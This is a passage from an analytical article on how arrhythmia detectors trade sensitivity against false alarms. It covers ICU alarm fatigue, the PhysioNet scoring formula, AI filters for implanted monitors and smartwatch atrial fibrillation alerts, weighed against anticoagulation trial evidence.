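Since 88.8% of the alarms were false, the PPV was about 11%. The monitors' sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from this figure, because the nurses reviewed only moments when an alarm went off. One patient caused 45% of the alarms. The spikes from this patient's heartbeats were too small for the monitor to count in most ECG leads, although they were large enough in the chest lead. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

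Many of the true alarms needed no response either. The monitors correctly flagged 168 runs of ventricular tachycardia, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, and only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. Accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment, so its 4,361 audible alarms would have been a nuisance even with a perfect detector. A silent message is better than an audible alarm for that rhythm at any detection threshold.

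Some alarms come from settings that nobody adjusted to the patient. One person with lasting AF had a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The monitor produced 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the AF, which was already known. With the patient's other alarms, the total came to 211 an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and silenced the AF alarm.

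### How false alarms affect the response to true ones

Alarm fatigue means that staff who hear many false or irrelevant alarms stop noticing them, respond more slowly or switch them off. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. US federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The review *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

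In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They classed an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward were not actionable. They also timed how long a nurse outside the room took to look at the patient. The more non-actionable alarms a patient had set off in the previous two hours (under 30, 30 to 79, or at least 80), the longer the nurse took.

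The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A nurse who has just checked a child several times may also have good reason to think the next alarm is harmless. The cameras captured only five alarms for critical arrhythmias, all false, so the result mostly concerns alarms for oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure.

Later research by the same group suggests that nurses do distinguish between alarms. According to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, nurses responded to alarms for a lethal arrhythmia in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for others. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that they responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Slower responses to false alarms are therefore well documented, but the evidence that false alarms delay the response to a dangerous arrhythmia is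 weaker and comes largely from individual deaths and nurses' self-reports.

If the effect is real, a monitor's sensitivity helps patients only when staff respond to its alarms in time. Suppose one monitor flags 99% of dangerous rhythms but sounds so often that staff respond in time to only 85% of its true alarms. Patients then get timely help for 84% of dangerous rhythms. If a second monitor flags 95% and staff respond in time to 95% of its true alarms, patients get timely help for 90%. These invented figures show how a less sensitive detector could protect more patients.

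The rule that sets the threshold from the relative harms of false alarms and missed arrhythmias treats the harm of a false alarm as fixed. With alarm fatigue, that harm would rise with the total number of alarms, including those unrelated to heart rhythm, so the same detector would need a higher threshold on a ward with many alarms than on one with few. In San Francisco, removing every false alarm of the six arrhythmia types would have cut audible alarms by only 3%, from 187 to about 181 per bed per day. A hospital might reduce fatigue more by changing its limits for oxygen or blood pressure than by making its VF detector less sensitive, especially as the VF detector in San Francisco gave only 51 false alarms in a month.

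### A score that counts a miss five times

PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, ran a contest in 2015 for programs that suppress false alarms without losing true ones. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes the contest's 1,250 alarms, which came from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. All were for life-threatening rhythms: asystole, VF or ventricular flutter, ventricular tachycardia, and an extremely slow or fast heart rate. Experts labelled each alarm true or false, and the organisers left out any the experts could not agree on. Contestants received 750 alarms for training, and the organisers kept 500 hidden for the test. Each program received the five minutes of ECG and pulse signals before an alarm and had to keep or suppress the alarm.

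The organisers ranked the programs by a single score:

Score = (TP + TN) ÷ (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

Here TP is the number of true alarms kept, TN the false alarms suppressed, FP the false alarms kept and FN the true alarms suppressed. Without the 5, the score would be ordinary accuracy. With 500 alarms, a nearly perfect program would score as follows:

- One false alarm kept = 499 ÷ 500 = 99.8%
- Five false alarms kept = 495 ÷ 500 = 99.0%
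- One true alarm suppressed = 499 ÷ 504 = 99.0%

One miss therefore costs as much as five false alarms, but only near a perfect score. Keeping a false alarm lowers the top of the fraction by one and leaves the bottom unchanged. Suppressing a true alarm lowers the top by one and also raises the bottom by four. The second change matters more when the score is high, and for small changes the ratio of the two penalties works out at:

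Implied cost ratio = 1 + 4 × score

When a program scores 83%, a miss lowers its score as much as 4.3 false alarms do, and when it scores 50%, as much as three. There is no clinical reason for a missed asystole to count less when the program is worse. A weighted sum of the errors, FP + 5 × FN, would have kept the ratio at five for every program.

The contest's best score for programs that had to decide immediately was 81.39. Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues (2019), in *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*, later reached 83.08 on the same hidden test, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The inputs were features of the rhythm, such as the longest gap between beats, and measures of signal quality that helped recognise noise.

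Part of that score came from a change made after the researchers had seen a first result on the hidden test, so the 83.08 may be somewhat optimistic. The first version scored 79.89 and kept only 74% of the true alarms for a slow heart rate. Au-Yeung and colleagues replaced the part that handled these alarms with a simple rule, which picks the most reliable signal and keeps the alarm if the slowest four beats in a row are below 46 a minute. Sensitivity for a slow heart rate rose to 97%, while specificity fell from 74% to 62%. The system also kept every true VF alarm, but the data contained only six. Even if all six were in the test, the result would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%.

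### Where the five comes from

Clifford and colleagues say that the score weights misses more heavily but give no reason for a weight of five. Au-Yeung and colleagues write that the weighting makes clinical sense because a missed alarm has greater consequences, which supports a weight above one but not five in particular. For each arrhythmia, they tried different penalties for a miss during training and kept the one that gave the highest score. The penalties they kept were between 1 and 1.4 times the penalty for a false alarm. They acknowledge that they did not do the lengthy analysis of risks to patients and desensitisation of staff needed to find the true ratio.

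The penalties of 1 to 1.4 are not estimates of clinical harm, and they differ from the ratio of more than four built into the score. The penalty that gives the best score can differ from that ratio because a random forest's votes need not be accurate probabilities.

If a program's probabilities were accurate, a ratio of five would mean suppressing any alarm with less than a 17% chance of being true. A nurse would then never hear an asystole alarm that had a one in ten chance of being real. That would make sense only if nine needless checks did more harm than missing one patient whose heart had stopped, which seems implausible even with generous allowance for alarm fatigue.

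A ratio of five is easier to defend for ventricular tachycardia. In San Francisco, 93% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms were for runs too short to need treatment, so most misses would have done little harm. The contest used the same weight for all five alarm types, although the harm of a miss differs greatly between them.

The alternative is to require that the program keep every true alarm, then measure how many false ones it removes. Au-Yeung and colleagues cite an earlier system that met this condition and removed 86% of false asystole alarms and all the false alarms for a very slow heart rate, but only 20% of those for ventricular tachycardia. Their own system removed 86% of the false ventricular tachycardia alarms but also 12% of the true ones. Which system is better depends on how many of those lost true alarms were for long runs, and the score doesn't distinguish long runs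 from short ones.

The effect on a ward also depends on what share of its alarms are true. Judging from the published figures, between 30% and 40% of the alarms in the hidden test were true, compared with 11% in San Francisco. If the 2019 system performed equally well in San Francisco, of every 1,000 alarms it would remove about 755 of the 888 false ones and about 6 of the 112 true ones, or roughly 135 false alarms for each true one. More than half of the remaining alarms would still be false.

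### False alerts per day

Staff workload is easier to judge from the number of false alerts per patient per day, which is similar to the count Wang proposed for hospital monitors. Lee and Chon (2026), in *AF-Mamba*, report this number for a neural network at several thresholds. The network uses an hour of intervals between heartbeats to predict whether AF will begin an hour later. Although it doesn't detect AF, its threshold works like a detector's. The test data came from 160 people who developed AF and 72 who did not.

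| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 95% | 82.2% | 4.3 |
| 0.30 | 89% | 94.3% | 1.4 |
| 0.66 | 77% | 99.4% | 0.15 |

The last column is the false-alarm rate multiplied by 24, because the network makes one decision an hour. A detector that decided every ten seconds would make 8,640 decisions a day, so a specificity of 99.4% would produce about 52 false alerts a day.

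Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one adds about 0.1 false alerts per person per day for each percentage point of sensitivity gained, and moving from the middle threshold to the loosest adds about 0.5. A clinic following 100 people without AF would receive about 15 false alerts a day at the strictest threshold, 137 at the middle one and 427 at the loosest. A clinic that knows how many alerts its staff can review may find it easier to choose a threshold from this column than to agree on a cost ratio, although its choice still implies one.

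The workload figures are uncertain. Lee and Chon chose the strictest threshold to allow at most 0.10 false alerts a day on validation data, but it produced 0.15 on the test data. When they tested the network on new collections of recordings, sensitivity ranged from 25% to 94% and specificity from 61% to 100%. A specificity of 61% would mean more than nine false alerts a day. They conclude that a threshold may need recalibrating for each new source of data.

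### Insertable cardiac monitors

An insertable cardiac monitor, also called an implantable loop recorder, sends its recordings to a clinic, where staff usually review them within a working day or so. Doctors mostly implant one to explain fainting or to look for AF after a stroke. The arrhythmia may occur only once in months, so the monitor has to be sensitive, and many of its detections are therefore false. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* (Fitzgerald, May and colleagues, 2026) cites false-positive shares of 46% to 86%, depending on the reason for the implant. These are shares of transmissions. Like the 88.8% from intensive care, they don't measure how many patients without an arrhythmia get a false alarm.

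The lowest figure comes from people whose doctors were monitoring them for AF. *High Specificity Wearable Device With Photoplethysmography and Six-Lead Electrocardiography* reported 201 false transmissions out of 440. Extra early beats were the most common cause of false alerts.

Monitoring can still be worthwhile when most alarms are false. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* followed 172 people with a monitor for a median of about three and a half years after a stroke with no clear cause. Before any AF diagnosis, the monitors raised 1,121 false AF alarms, and 48 correct alarms led to a diagnosis, or about 23 false alarms per diagnosis. Finding AF in these people can change the treatment that prevents another stroke.

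Whether 23 false alarms per diagnosis is a heavy burden depends on how long each takes to check, and estimates differ widely. A widely used estimate is 11 to 13 minutes per transmission, which would add up to about four and a half hours per diagnosis. Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Implantable cardiac monitors*, timed nine reviewers in five hospitals and found an average of 34 seconds per recording, which would add up to 13 minutes. The longer estimate covers handling a whole transmission, while the shorter one covers only looking at one ECG and moving to the next. Any cost ratio based on staff time therefore varies about twentyfold depending on the estimate used.

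In the randomised trial by Fitzgerald and colleagues, 50 people had remote monitoring and 50 had office visits only. The median time from an arrhythmia to its diagnosis was zero days with remote monitoring and 40 days without. Staff spent about half an hour per patient in both groups. Patients sent a median of 5.5 transmissions in a year, but one sent 1,941. When a few patients produce most of the alerts, a clinic can adjust those patients' settings without making the detector less sensitive for everyone else.

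### Filters after a sensitive detector

Manufacturers now run a second algorithm, a larger neural network on a server, on the recordings after the device transmits them. The monitor keeps its low threshold, and the network sorts its detections into true and false. As with the defibrillator that checks twice, this filter can only remove detections, not add them.

A filter's threshold can reflect how bad it would be to lose a true event. Van Krimpen, John and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*, built a filter for suspected AF episodes from pacemakers and ICDs. It acts only when its top prediction has a probability above 95% and leaves the rest to staff. If the probabilities are accurate, discarding an alert only at 95% certainty treats a miss as at least 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. On 4,271 episodes from a hospital outside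 the training data, the filter decided 91.9% and made two errors, both false alarms that it labelled as AF. But 3,125 of those episodes, all real AF, came from six patients, so the test is weak evidence of how safely the filter discards false ones.

Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues applied such a filter, a neural network, to detections from Abbott's Assert-IQ monitor. It raised the PPV from 79.9% to 93.6% without losing a true detection. When averaged over patients, the PPV rose less, from 69.1% to 76.5%. The filter removed 81% of the false detections caused by normal variation in heart rate, 74% of those caused by noise and 63% of those caused by early beats.

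The patients also wore a Holter, which recorded the rhythm independently, so the study could reveal any true events that the filter removed. However, the true detections came from only 39 people. If each person counts as one observation, the result is compatible with a filter that loses true episodes in up to 9% of people with AF. All the participants already had AF that drugs had failed to control, and their 522 episodes lasted seven and a half hours on average. The study therefore provides little evidence about a first, short episode in someone who has had a stroke, or about the years of monitoring after the first week. Five of the authors work for Abbott.

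### What happened to the filtered events

Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, studied AccuRhythm, Medtronic's filter for AF and pause alerts, in routine care. Four Scottish hospitals switched it on for all their patients in May 2025. The researchers compared alerts before and after the switch in the same 445 people, nearly all of whom had a monitor because of fainting. The number of alerts that staff had to review fell by 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509.

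The filter accounts for only part of that fall. It suppressed 1,007 alerts in the second period, so without it staff would have seen 3,516, which is still 745 fewer than before. The study had no control group, so the cause of that remaining difference is unknown. The hospitals may have changed settings, and 104 patients lost their connection at times. The second period may also have been shorter than the twelve months reported, because the paper appeared only eleven months after the filter was switched on. The best estimate of the filter's effect is the 29% of potential alerts that it suppressed (1,007 of 3,516).

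Alexander and colleagues estimate that this saved 185 to 218 hours of staff time a year, at 11 to 13 minutes per alert. At 34 seconds per alert, the saving would be under ten hours. The benefit was also very uneven, since 7% of the patients produced more than 90% of the alerts.

Nobody reviewed the 1,007 suppressed alerts, so we don't know how many were real, and the study did not follow the patients' health. The 120 suppressed pause alerts matter most, because a single pause can explain why someone faints and lead to a pacemaker. AccuRhythm reduces the risk of missing a real event by always passing on events such as those the patient linked to symptoms, infrequent pauses and AF lasting more than an hour. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) summarises Medtronic's validation data, in which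 the filter kept 99.2% of true AF alerts and all the true pauses.

Katapadi and colleagues also compared 19,320 patients at 140 American clinics. For every 600 patients, monitors with AccuRhythm produced 2,110 alerts a year that needed no action, compared with 5,078 for other monitors. This comparison has the same limitation, because it counts only alerts that passed the filter. The patients had different models from four manufacturers, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. Two of the study's authors work for Medtronic.

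Bisignani and colleagues applied SmartECG, a filter made by Biotronik, to 61,517 recordings from 368 patients, and it labelled 42.8% of them false. A panel of three physicians then reviewed 2,000 of the monitor's detections without regard to the filter's labels. They judged 708 to be true arrhythmias, of which the filter had rejected 15. After adjustment for the mix of arrhythmias in the full data, the filter rejected 2.6% of true arrhythmias. For AF, the figure was 4.4% (5 of 114), but the first two physicians disagreed on 8.6% of the AF recordings, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

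Of the 15 patients who had a true recording removed by the filter, 12 had the same arrhythmia correctly recognised earlier or within three days, and another had a related event recognised the same day. The other two had no further recordings of that arrhythmia that could have corrected the error. Applied to all the recordings, the panel's results suggest that the filter removed nearly 50 false recordings for each true one, saving about half an hour of review at 34 seconds each. Since two of the 15 losses were left uncorrected, the filter saved roughly three and a half hours of staff time for each patient whose arrhythmia may have gone unnoticed. That saving does not seem to justify the risk of missing AF after a stroke, or a pause that causes fainting, though two patients are too few for a firm estimate.

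Unlike AccuRhythm, SmartECG labels recordings without hiding them, so a clinic can still review the rejected ones. A clinic whose filter hides them could ask the manufacturer for a random sample. If staff reviewed a random 300 of the 1,007 alerts suppressed in Scotland and found no true ones, they could be fairly confident that no more than about 1% of the suppressed alerts were true. At 34 seconds per alert, the review would take less than three hours.

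## What balance suits a watch worn by mostly healthy people?

Doctors implant a cardiac monitor when they already have a reason to look for an arrhythmia, but most people with a smartwatch have no such reason. A false alarm from the watch normally leads only to a follow-up ECG, so it does much less harm than an unnecessary shock. But undiagnosed AF is so rare among wearers that most alarms from even a fairly specific detector can be false.

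### How rarity lowers the PPV

The formula for the PPV is a form of Bayes' rule. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones, instead of by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is correct:

Odds after a flag = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

The left-hand bracket is the odds of AF before the test, and the right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Watches that record an ECG have a pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 94%, which gives a ratio of 0.86 ÷ 0.06 = 14.3. The PPV is the odds after a flag divided by one plus those odds.

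| Prevalence of AF | Odds before the test | Odds after a flag | PPV | False flags per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 to 3 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 6% | 1 to 15.7 | 0.9 to 1 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.14 to 1 | 13% | 6.9 |

At a prevalence of 1%, the PPV depends almost entirely on specificity. In a group of 10,000 people, the watch flags 86 of the 100 with AF and 594 of the 9,900 without it. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift the PPV only from 13% to 14%, whereas raising the specificity to 99.5% would lift it to 63%.

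Only the prevalence varies in the table. El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues (2026) caution in *From wrist to heart* that results vary too much between studies for the pooled figures to predict how a particular watch would perform in a real screening population.

### Repeated readings

A watch tests its wearer repeatedly. If each reading has a specificity of 99% and the errors are independent, a healthy wearer has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 readings without a false flag, so 63% of healthy wearers would get at least one. A watch that takes a reading every two hours reaches 100 readings in just over eight days.

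In practice, false flags cluster in certain people. Apple (2020) tested its watch's ECG app on people with frequent early beats from the atria. Of the recordings the app could classify, it labelled 23.5% as AF. At that rate, one of these people would have a 93% chance of at least one false AF result in ten classifiable recordings. In the extreme case where every false flag came from the same 1% of wearers, the other 99% would never get one, however many readings their watches took.

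Apple's background pulse alert reduces false alarms by requiring several irregular readings. About every two hours, if the wearer is still, the watch uses PPG to record a tachogram, a short series of the gaps between pulses. If the tachogram is irregular, the watch takes more, at least 15 minutes apart. It alerts the wearer if five of six consecutive tachograms within 48 hours are irregular, and two regular ones reset the count.

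If one healthy reading in 100 were falsely irregular and the errors were independent, the chance that at least four of the next five would also be wrong is about 1 in 20 million. The rule therefore removes nearly all false alerts caused by random noise. It does little to prevent alerts for a rhythm that stays irregular for hours but is not AF. In a sub-study by Apple, 57 people received an alert while wearing an ECG patch. Of these, 45 were in AF, 11 had another clinically relevant arrhythmia and one had neither.

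Requiring five readings at least 15 minutes apart makes the watch miss short episodes. The readings take at least an hour, so a single half-hour episode cannot trigger an alert. The watch may also miss longer episodes, because the extra readings begin only after a routine reading falls within the episode. Suppose a watch takes a routine reading every two hours, makes no errors, and has a wearer who sits still. It would catch a 90-minute episode only if a routine reading fell in the first 30 minutes, which has a 25% chance of happening. It would catch half of all two-hour episodes and every three-hour one.

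Fitbit's software can detect somewhat shorter episodes. It analyses the pulse continuously while the wearer is still, in overlapping five-minute windows, and sends an alert after 11 irregular windows in a row, which span 30 minutes.

### The Apple, Fitbit and Huawei studies

Three large studies, none with a control group, tested wearable devices' pulse alerts on people who used the devices. *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation* (Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2019) reported the Apple Heart Study, and *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in a Large Population Using Wearable Devices* (Lubitz, Faranesh and colleagues, 2022) reported the Fitbit study. In both, participants said they had never been diagnosed with AF. Those who received an alert could have a video consultation with a doctor, and the researchers then mailed them an ECG patch to wear for up to a week.

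*Mobile Health Technology for Atrial Fibrillation Screening Using Photoplethysmography-Based Smart Devices* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studied Huawei devices in China. Doctors followed up the devices' alerts with a clinical evaluation, an ECG or a 24-hour Holter monitor.

| | Apple | Fitbit | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 419,297 | 455,699 | 187,912 |
| Aged 65 or over | 5.9% | 12% | 1.8% |
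| People alerted | 2,161 (0.52%) | 4,728 (1.0%) | 424 (0.23%) |
| Alerted people with usable follow-up | 450 | 1,057 | 262 |
| AF found at follow-up | 34% | 32% | 87% |
| AF at the moment of a later alert | 84% (72 of 86) | 98% (221 of 225) | not reported per person |

Guo and colleagues also report a PPV of 91.6%, but they calculated it from about 204,000 suspected episodes in those 262 people. Counting each person once gives the 87% in the table, which is not directly comparable with Apple's 34% because doctors in Guo's study could diagnose AF without a patch. In a later Huawei screening of 2.8 million people, doctors confirmed AF in 94% of the alerted users who consulted one (*Smartwatch app accurately detects atrial fibrillation in large Chinese study*, Cardiovascular Business).

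Huawei's software sent an alert if all of the first ten readings suggested AF. After more than ten readings, it sent one if the share suggesting AF exceeded a threshold. The developers set that threshold to make sensitivity as high as possible while keeping the PPV above 85%. This keeps most alerts correct but, like the sensitivity floor for AEDs, doesn't specify how harmful a false alert is relative to a missed case of AF.

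Fink points out that 52% of the people in the Apple study were between 22 and 39, although AF and the strokes it causes mainly affect older people. Older participants received a disproportionate share of the alerts. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled atrial fibrillation detection using smartwatches*, 3.2% of Apple's participants aged 65 or over received an alert, about six times the overall rate. In the Fitbit study, people of that age made up 12% of the participants and 44% of those alerted.

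The overall alert rate in the Apple study was 0.52%, which among 100 million wearers would mean about half a million alerts in four months. Stanford Medicine (2019), whose researchers ran the study, presented this low rate as easing fears of too many notifications, but the rate does not measure whether the alerts are correct.

### Why 34% and 84% are both right

In the Apple Heart Study, the patch showed AF in 34% of the people who wore one after an alert. The 84% PPV was measured only in people who received another alert while wearing the patch, and is the share of them whose patch showed AF at the same time.

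The 34% is the share of 450 alerted people who had AF while wearing the patch, which they put on an average of 13 days after the alert. Early AF often comes and goes, so a person could have been in AF at the time of the alert and in a normal rhythm throughout the week they wore the patch. The 84% comes from the 86 people who received another alert while wearing the patch, 72 of whom were in AF at that moment.

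A week is a short time to look for intermittent AF. In *Wearable smartwatches for atrial fibrillation detection and burden estimation after ablation*, Aguilar, Macle and colleagues (2025) used implanted-monitor data from 346 people who had undergone ablation, which destroys the heart tissue that triggers AF. They simulated how often other methods would detect AF that had returned. Three week-long ECG recordings, spread over the year, would have found it in only 42% of the people whose implanted monitors recorded it. AF after ablation is often very brief, so a patch probably does better in people whose watch has already raised an alert, but it must still miss AF in some of them.

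The PPV of a first alert matters most to a new user, and it is probably between these two figures. The 34% is likely too low because people got the patch some time after their alert. The 84% is likely too high because, as Lubitz and colleagues explain, people who have already had an alert are much more likely to have AF than the general population. By Bayes' rule, this raises the PPV of their next alert. The same applies to Fitbit's 32% and 98%.

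Only about a fifth of the alerted people in each study returned a usable patch. Those who did may have differed from the rest, for example by being more worried or having more symptoms.

### The AF that watches miss

None of the three studies could measure sensitivity, because the researchers sent patches or offered check-ups only to people who had received an alert. Nobody knows how many participants with AF received no alert. MedTech Dive quotes the Apple paper's statement that the study was not designed "to measure sensitivity, specificity, or false positive results".

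The alert rate sets a minimum for specificity. Even if every alert had been false, about 99.5% of participants without AF in the Apple study and 99.0% in the Fitbit study would have received no alert over roughly four months.

Lubitz and colleagues report a sensitivity of 67.6% for Fitbit, measured during the week in which 1,057 people who had already received an alert wore the patch. Sensitivity is probably lower in the general population, because this group excluded people whose AF never lasts long enough to trigger an alert. The software also works mainly during sleep, when the wearer is still, and 22% of the people with AF on the patch had it only while awake.

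The survey at the end of the study suggests that the watches missed many cases. In it, 454 people who had received an alert and 2,363 who had not reported a new diagnosis of AF. If all these reports were accurate, the watches flagged only 16% of the respondents with new AF. Some respondents may have misunderstood a diagnosis or reported an old one, so this is not a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

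A better test compares the watch with an implanted monitor. Wasserlauf, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF*, gave an Apple Watch to 30 people who had an implanted device and a history of AF. Over six months, 11 of them had an episode of at least an hour while wearing the watch, and it alerted eight of the 11, a sensitivity of 73%. With so few people, the true sensitivity could be from about 39% to 94%. The watch detected 21 of 35 episodes and raised one false alert.

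Another 35 episodes happened while the watch was off the wrist, often because it was charging or the wearer was asleep. The watch therefore detected 21 of all 70 episodes, or 30%. Five people had AF only when they were not wearing it. The 88% sensitivity that the American College of Cardiology cites for Apple's alert comes from a comparison with an ECG patch, and a figure like that covers only the time when the watch is worn.

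The AF that watch alerts miss tends to be brief. In the simulation by Aguilar and colleagues, with the watch worn from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., Apple's alert would have missed 29% of the people whose AF returned, and Fitbit's 36%. The typical person missed by either alert was in AF 0.004% of the time, or about 16 minutes in nine months. Among the 89 people who were in AF more than 0.1% of the time (about six and a half hours), Apple's alert missed one and Fitbit's missed two.

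These results are somewhat optimistic because they come from a simulation in which the watch recognised AF correctly at every check and needed only three irregular readings out of five, whereas Apple's rule requires five out of six. Still, a watch that requires several irregular readings appears to miss mainly the shortest episodes of AF, so the harm from missing them depends on how dangerous short episodes are.

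### What finding AF is worth

The main reason to find silent AF is to prevent strokes with anticoagulants, which can also cause bleeding. Two randomised trials tested anticoagulants in people whose pacemakers or other implanted devices had recorded short episodes of AF that no ordinary ECG had shown. *Recent-onset atrial fibrillation* (Svennberg, Freedman and colleagues, 2025) summarises both trials.

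- NOAH-AFNET 6 compared edoxaban with aspirin or placebo. The organisers stopped it early because a benefit looked unlikely and the drug appeared to do harm. Strokes, other clots and cardiovascular deaths together were about as common in both groups, while major bleeding and deaths from any cause were more common with edoxaban.
- ARTESiA compared apixaban with aspirin in 4,012 people whose AF had lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. Strokes and other clots occurred in 0.78% of people a year with apixaban and 1.24% with aspirin (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.88). Major bleeding was 36% more common with apixaban, or 80% more common while people were actually taking it.

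Pooling the two trials gives a 32% reduction in strokes and other clots and a 62% increase in major bleeding, with no increase in fatal bleeding. The trials conflict less than they seem to, since NOAH-AFNET 6 had few strokes and could easily have missed a reduction of that size. But the risk was low to begin with, so the absolute benefit is small. At the rates in ARTESiA, doctors would have to treat about 217 people for a year to prevent one stroke or other clot.

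Screening trials measure the combined effect of looking for AF and treating it. Their results are weaker still, partly because most people screened turn out not to have AF.

The Danish LOOP trial (2021) gave implanted recorders to 1,501 of 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had other risk factors for stroke. Doctors found AF in 32% of the people with recorders and 12% of the others. Strokes and other clots were 20% less common among people with recorders, but chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval from a 39% reduction to a 5% increase). Much of the AF in the LOOP recordings was also mild. Svennberg and colleagues report that it did not progress in half of the people who had it and disappeared completely in a quarter.

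Svennberg and colleagues found only one screening trial that reduced its main outcome, a combination of death, stroke, other clots and major bleeding. That trial, the Swedish STROKESTOP (2021), invited 75- and 76-year-olds to record their own ECGs with a handheld device for two weeks, and it reduced the outcome by 4%. Only about half of those invited took part, which diluted any benefit. GUARD-AF (2024), an American trial of a two-week ECG patch in people aged 70 or over, stopped recruiting early with 11,905 participants and found no reduction in strokes.

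Combining four randomised trials with 35,836 participants gives a clearer but still modest result. Screening reduced strokes by 9% (95% interval 1% to 16%) in this pooled analysis, cited in *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* (Askarinejad, Lane and colleagues, 2025).

None of these trials tested a consumer watch. Stump, Brügger and Badertscher wrote in *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs in the Era of Smart* (October 2026) that no published trial had assessed whether smartwatches reduce strokes. Heartline, a trial designed to answer that question, was still unpublished. SAFER will test screening with ECGs and aims to recruit about 82,000 people over 70 in England.

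Screening bodies have been cautious for the same reason. The US Preventive Services Task Force concluded in 2018, and again in 2022, that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits of ECG screening for AF against its harms. Guo and colleagues noted in 2019 that the UK National Screening Committee recommended against a national programme. The European Society of Cardiology was more favourable in its 2024 guidelines. It recommends checking the heart rhythm of everyone aged 65 or over during medical visits, and advises doctors to consider longer ECG screening for people aged 75 or over.

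### How a small benefit raises the threshold

If treating AF helps only slightly, missing it does little net harm, so the ratio *r* is smaller and the threshold, 1 ÷ (1 + *r*), is higher.

We can estimate the size of this effect from an analysis of ARTESiA, which Svennberg and colleagues cite. It divided patients by CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, a scale of stroke risk. The table gives events per 100 people treated for a year. For the last two columns, we assume that a stroke is as bad as two major bleeds, and that in the high-risk group a miss does nine times as much net harm as a false alarm.

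| Stroke risk score | Strokes and clots prevented | Major bleeds caused | Net benefit, in bleeds avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | 1.28 | 0.68 | 1.88 | 10% |
| 4 or below | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 37% |

The net benefit in the lower-risk group is about a fifth of that in the high-risk group, so *r* falls from 9 to 1.7. The detector should then alert a person only if the probability of AF is at least 37%. If a stroke were only as bad as one major bleed, the net benefit in the lower-risk group would be close to zero and its threshold would be 63%, even if *r* stayed at 9 in the high-risk group.

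A cost calculation gives a similar result. Bench's cost model assumed that detecting AF would avoid the patient's whole yearly stroke cost. If the stroke risk were 1% a year, about what the two anticoagulant trials found, and treatment reduced it by 32%, a miss would cost $144 instead of the $1,123 in Bench's lowest-risk case, and the threshold would rise from 0.38 to 0.83. The model leaves out death and disability, so 0.83 is too high to take literally.

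The trial results may not transfer directly to watch users. The AF that a watch detects is often more extensive than the AF in the anticoagulant trials. Among the Fitbit users whose patch confirmed AF, the median longest episode was seven hours, and they spent a median of 7% of the time in AF. Longer AF generally carries a higher risk of stroke, so treatment might help watch users more. But a typical watch user is decades younger than the trial patients. A 35-year-old with no other risk factors has such a low risk of stroke that doctors would seldom prescribe an anticoagulant even after confirming AF.

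The strict alert rules seem about right for mostly healthy users. The AF they miss is mostly brief, and finding it would probably not change treatment. The same rules may be too strict for an older person with several risk factors.

### The harm of false alerts

Researchers have measured the harms of false alerts much less thoroughly than their frequency. In the Apple study, 57% of the 1,376 alerted people who answered a survey had contacted a healthcare provider outside the study. This includes people who had AF, for whom the visit was useful. In the Fitbit study, 1,124 people (0.25% of all participants) reported stress or anxiety from taking part, and no participant had a serious adverse event. Lubitz and colleagues did not report how many of those 1,124 had received an alert. They also had no access to medical records, so they could not count the extra tests, treatments or costs that followed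 alerts.

People whose alerts the patch did not confirm are the hardest to advise. In both studies, they made up about two-thirds of those who returned a patch. Some had AF that the patch missed, and others never had it. Lubitz and colleagues write that nobody knows how long doctors should keep monitoring this group. *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies* describes a wider worry that repeatedly screening low-risk people leads to overdiagnosis, overtreatment and low-value care. A false negative can also do harm if someone with symptoms takes the lack of an alert as proof that their heart is healthy.

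### The case for wide screening

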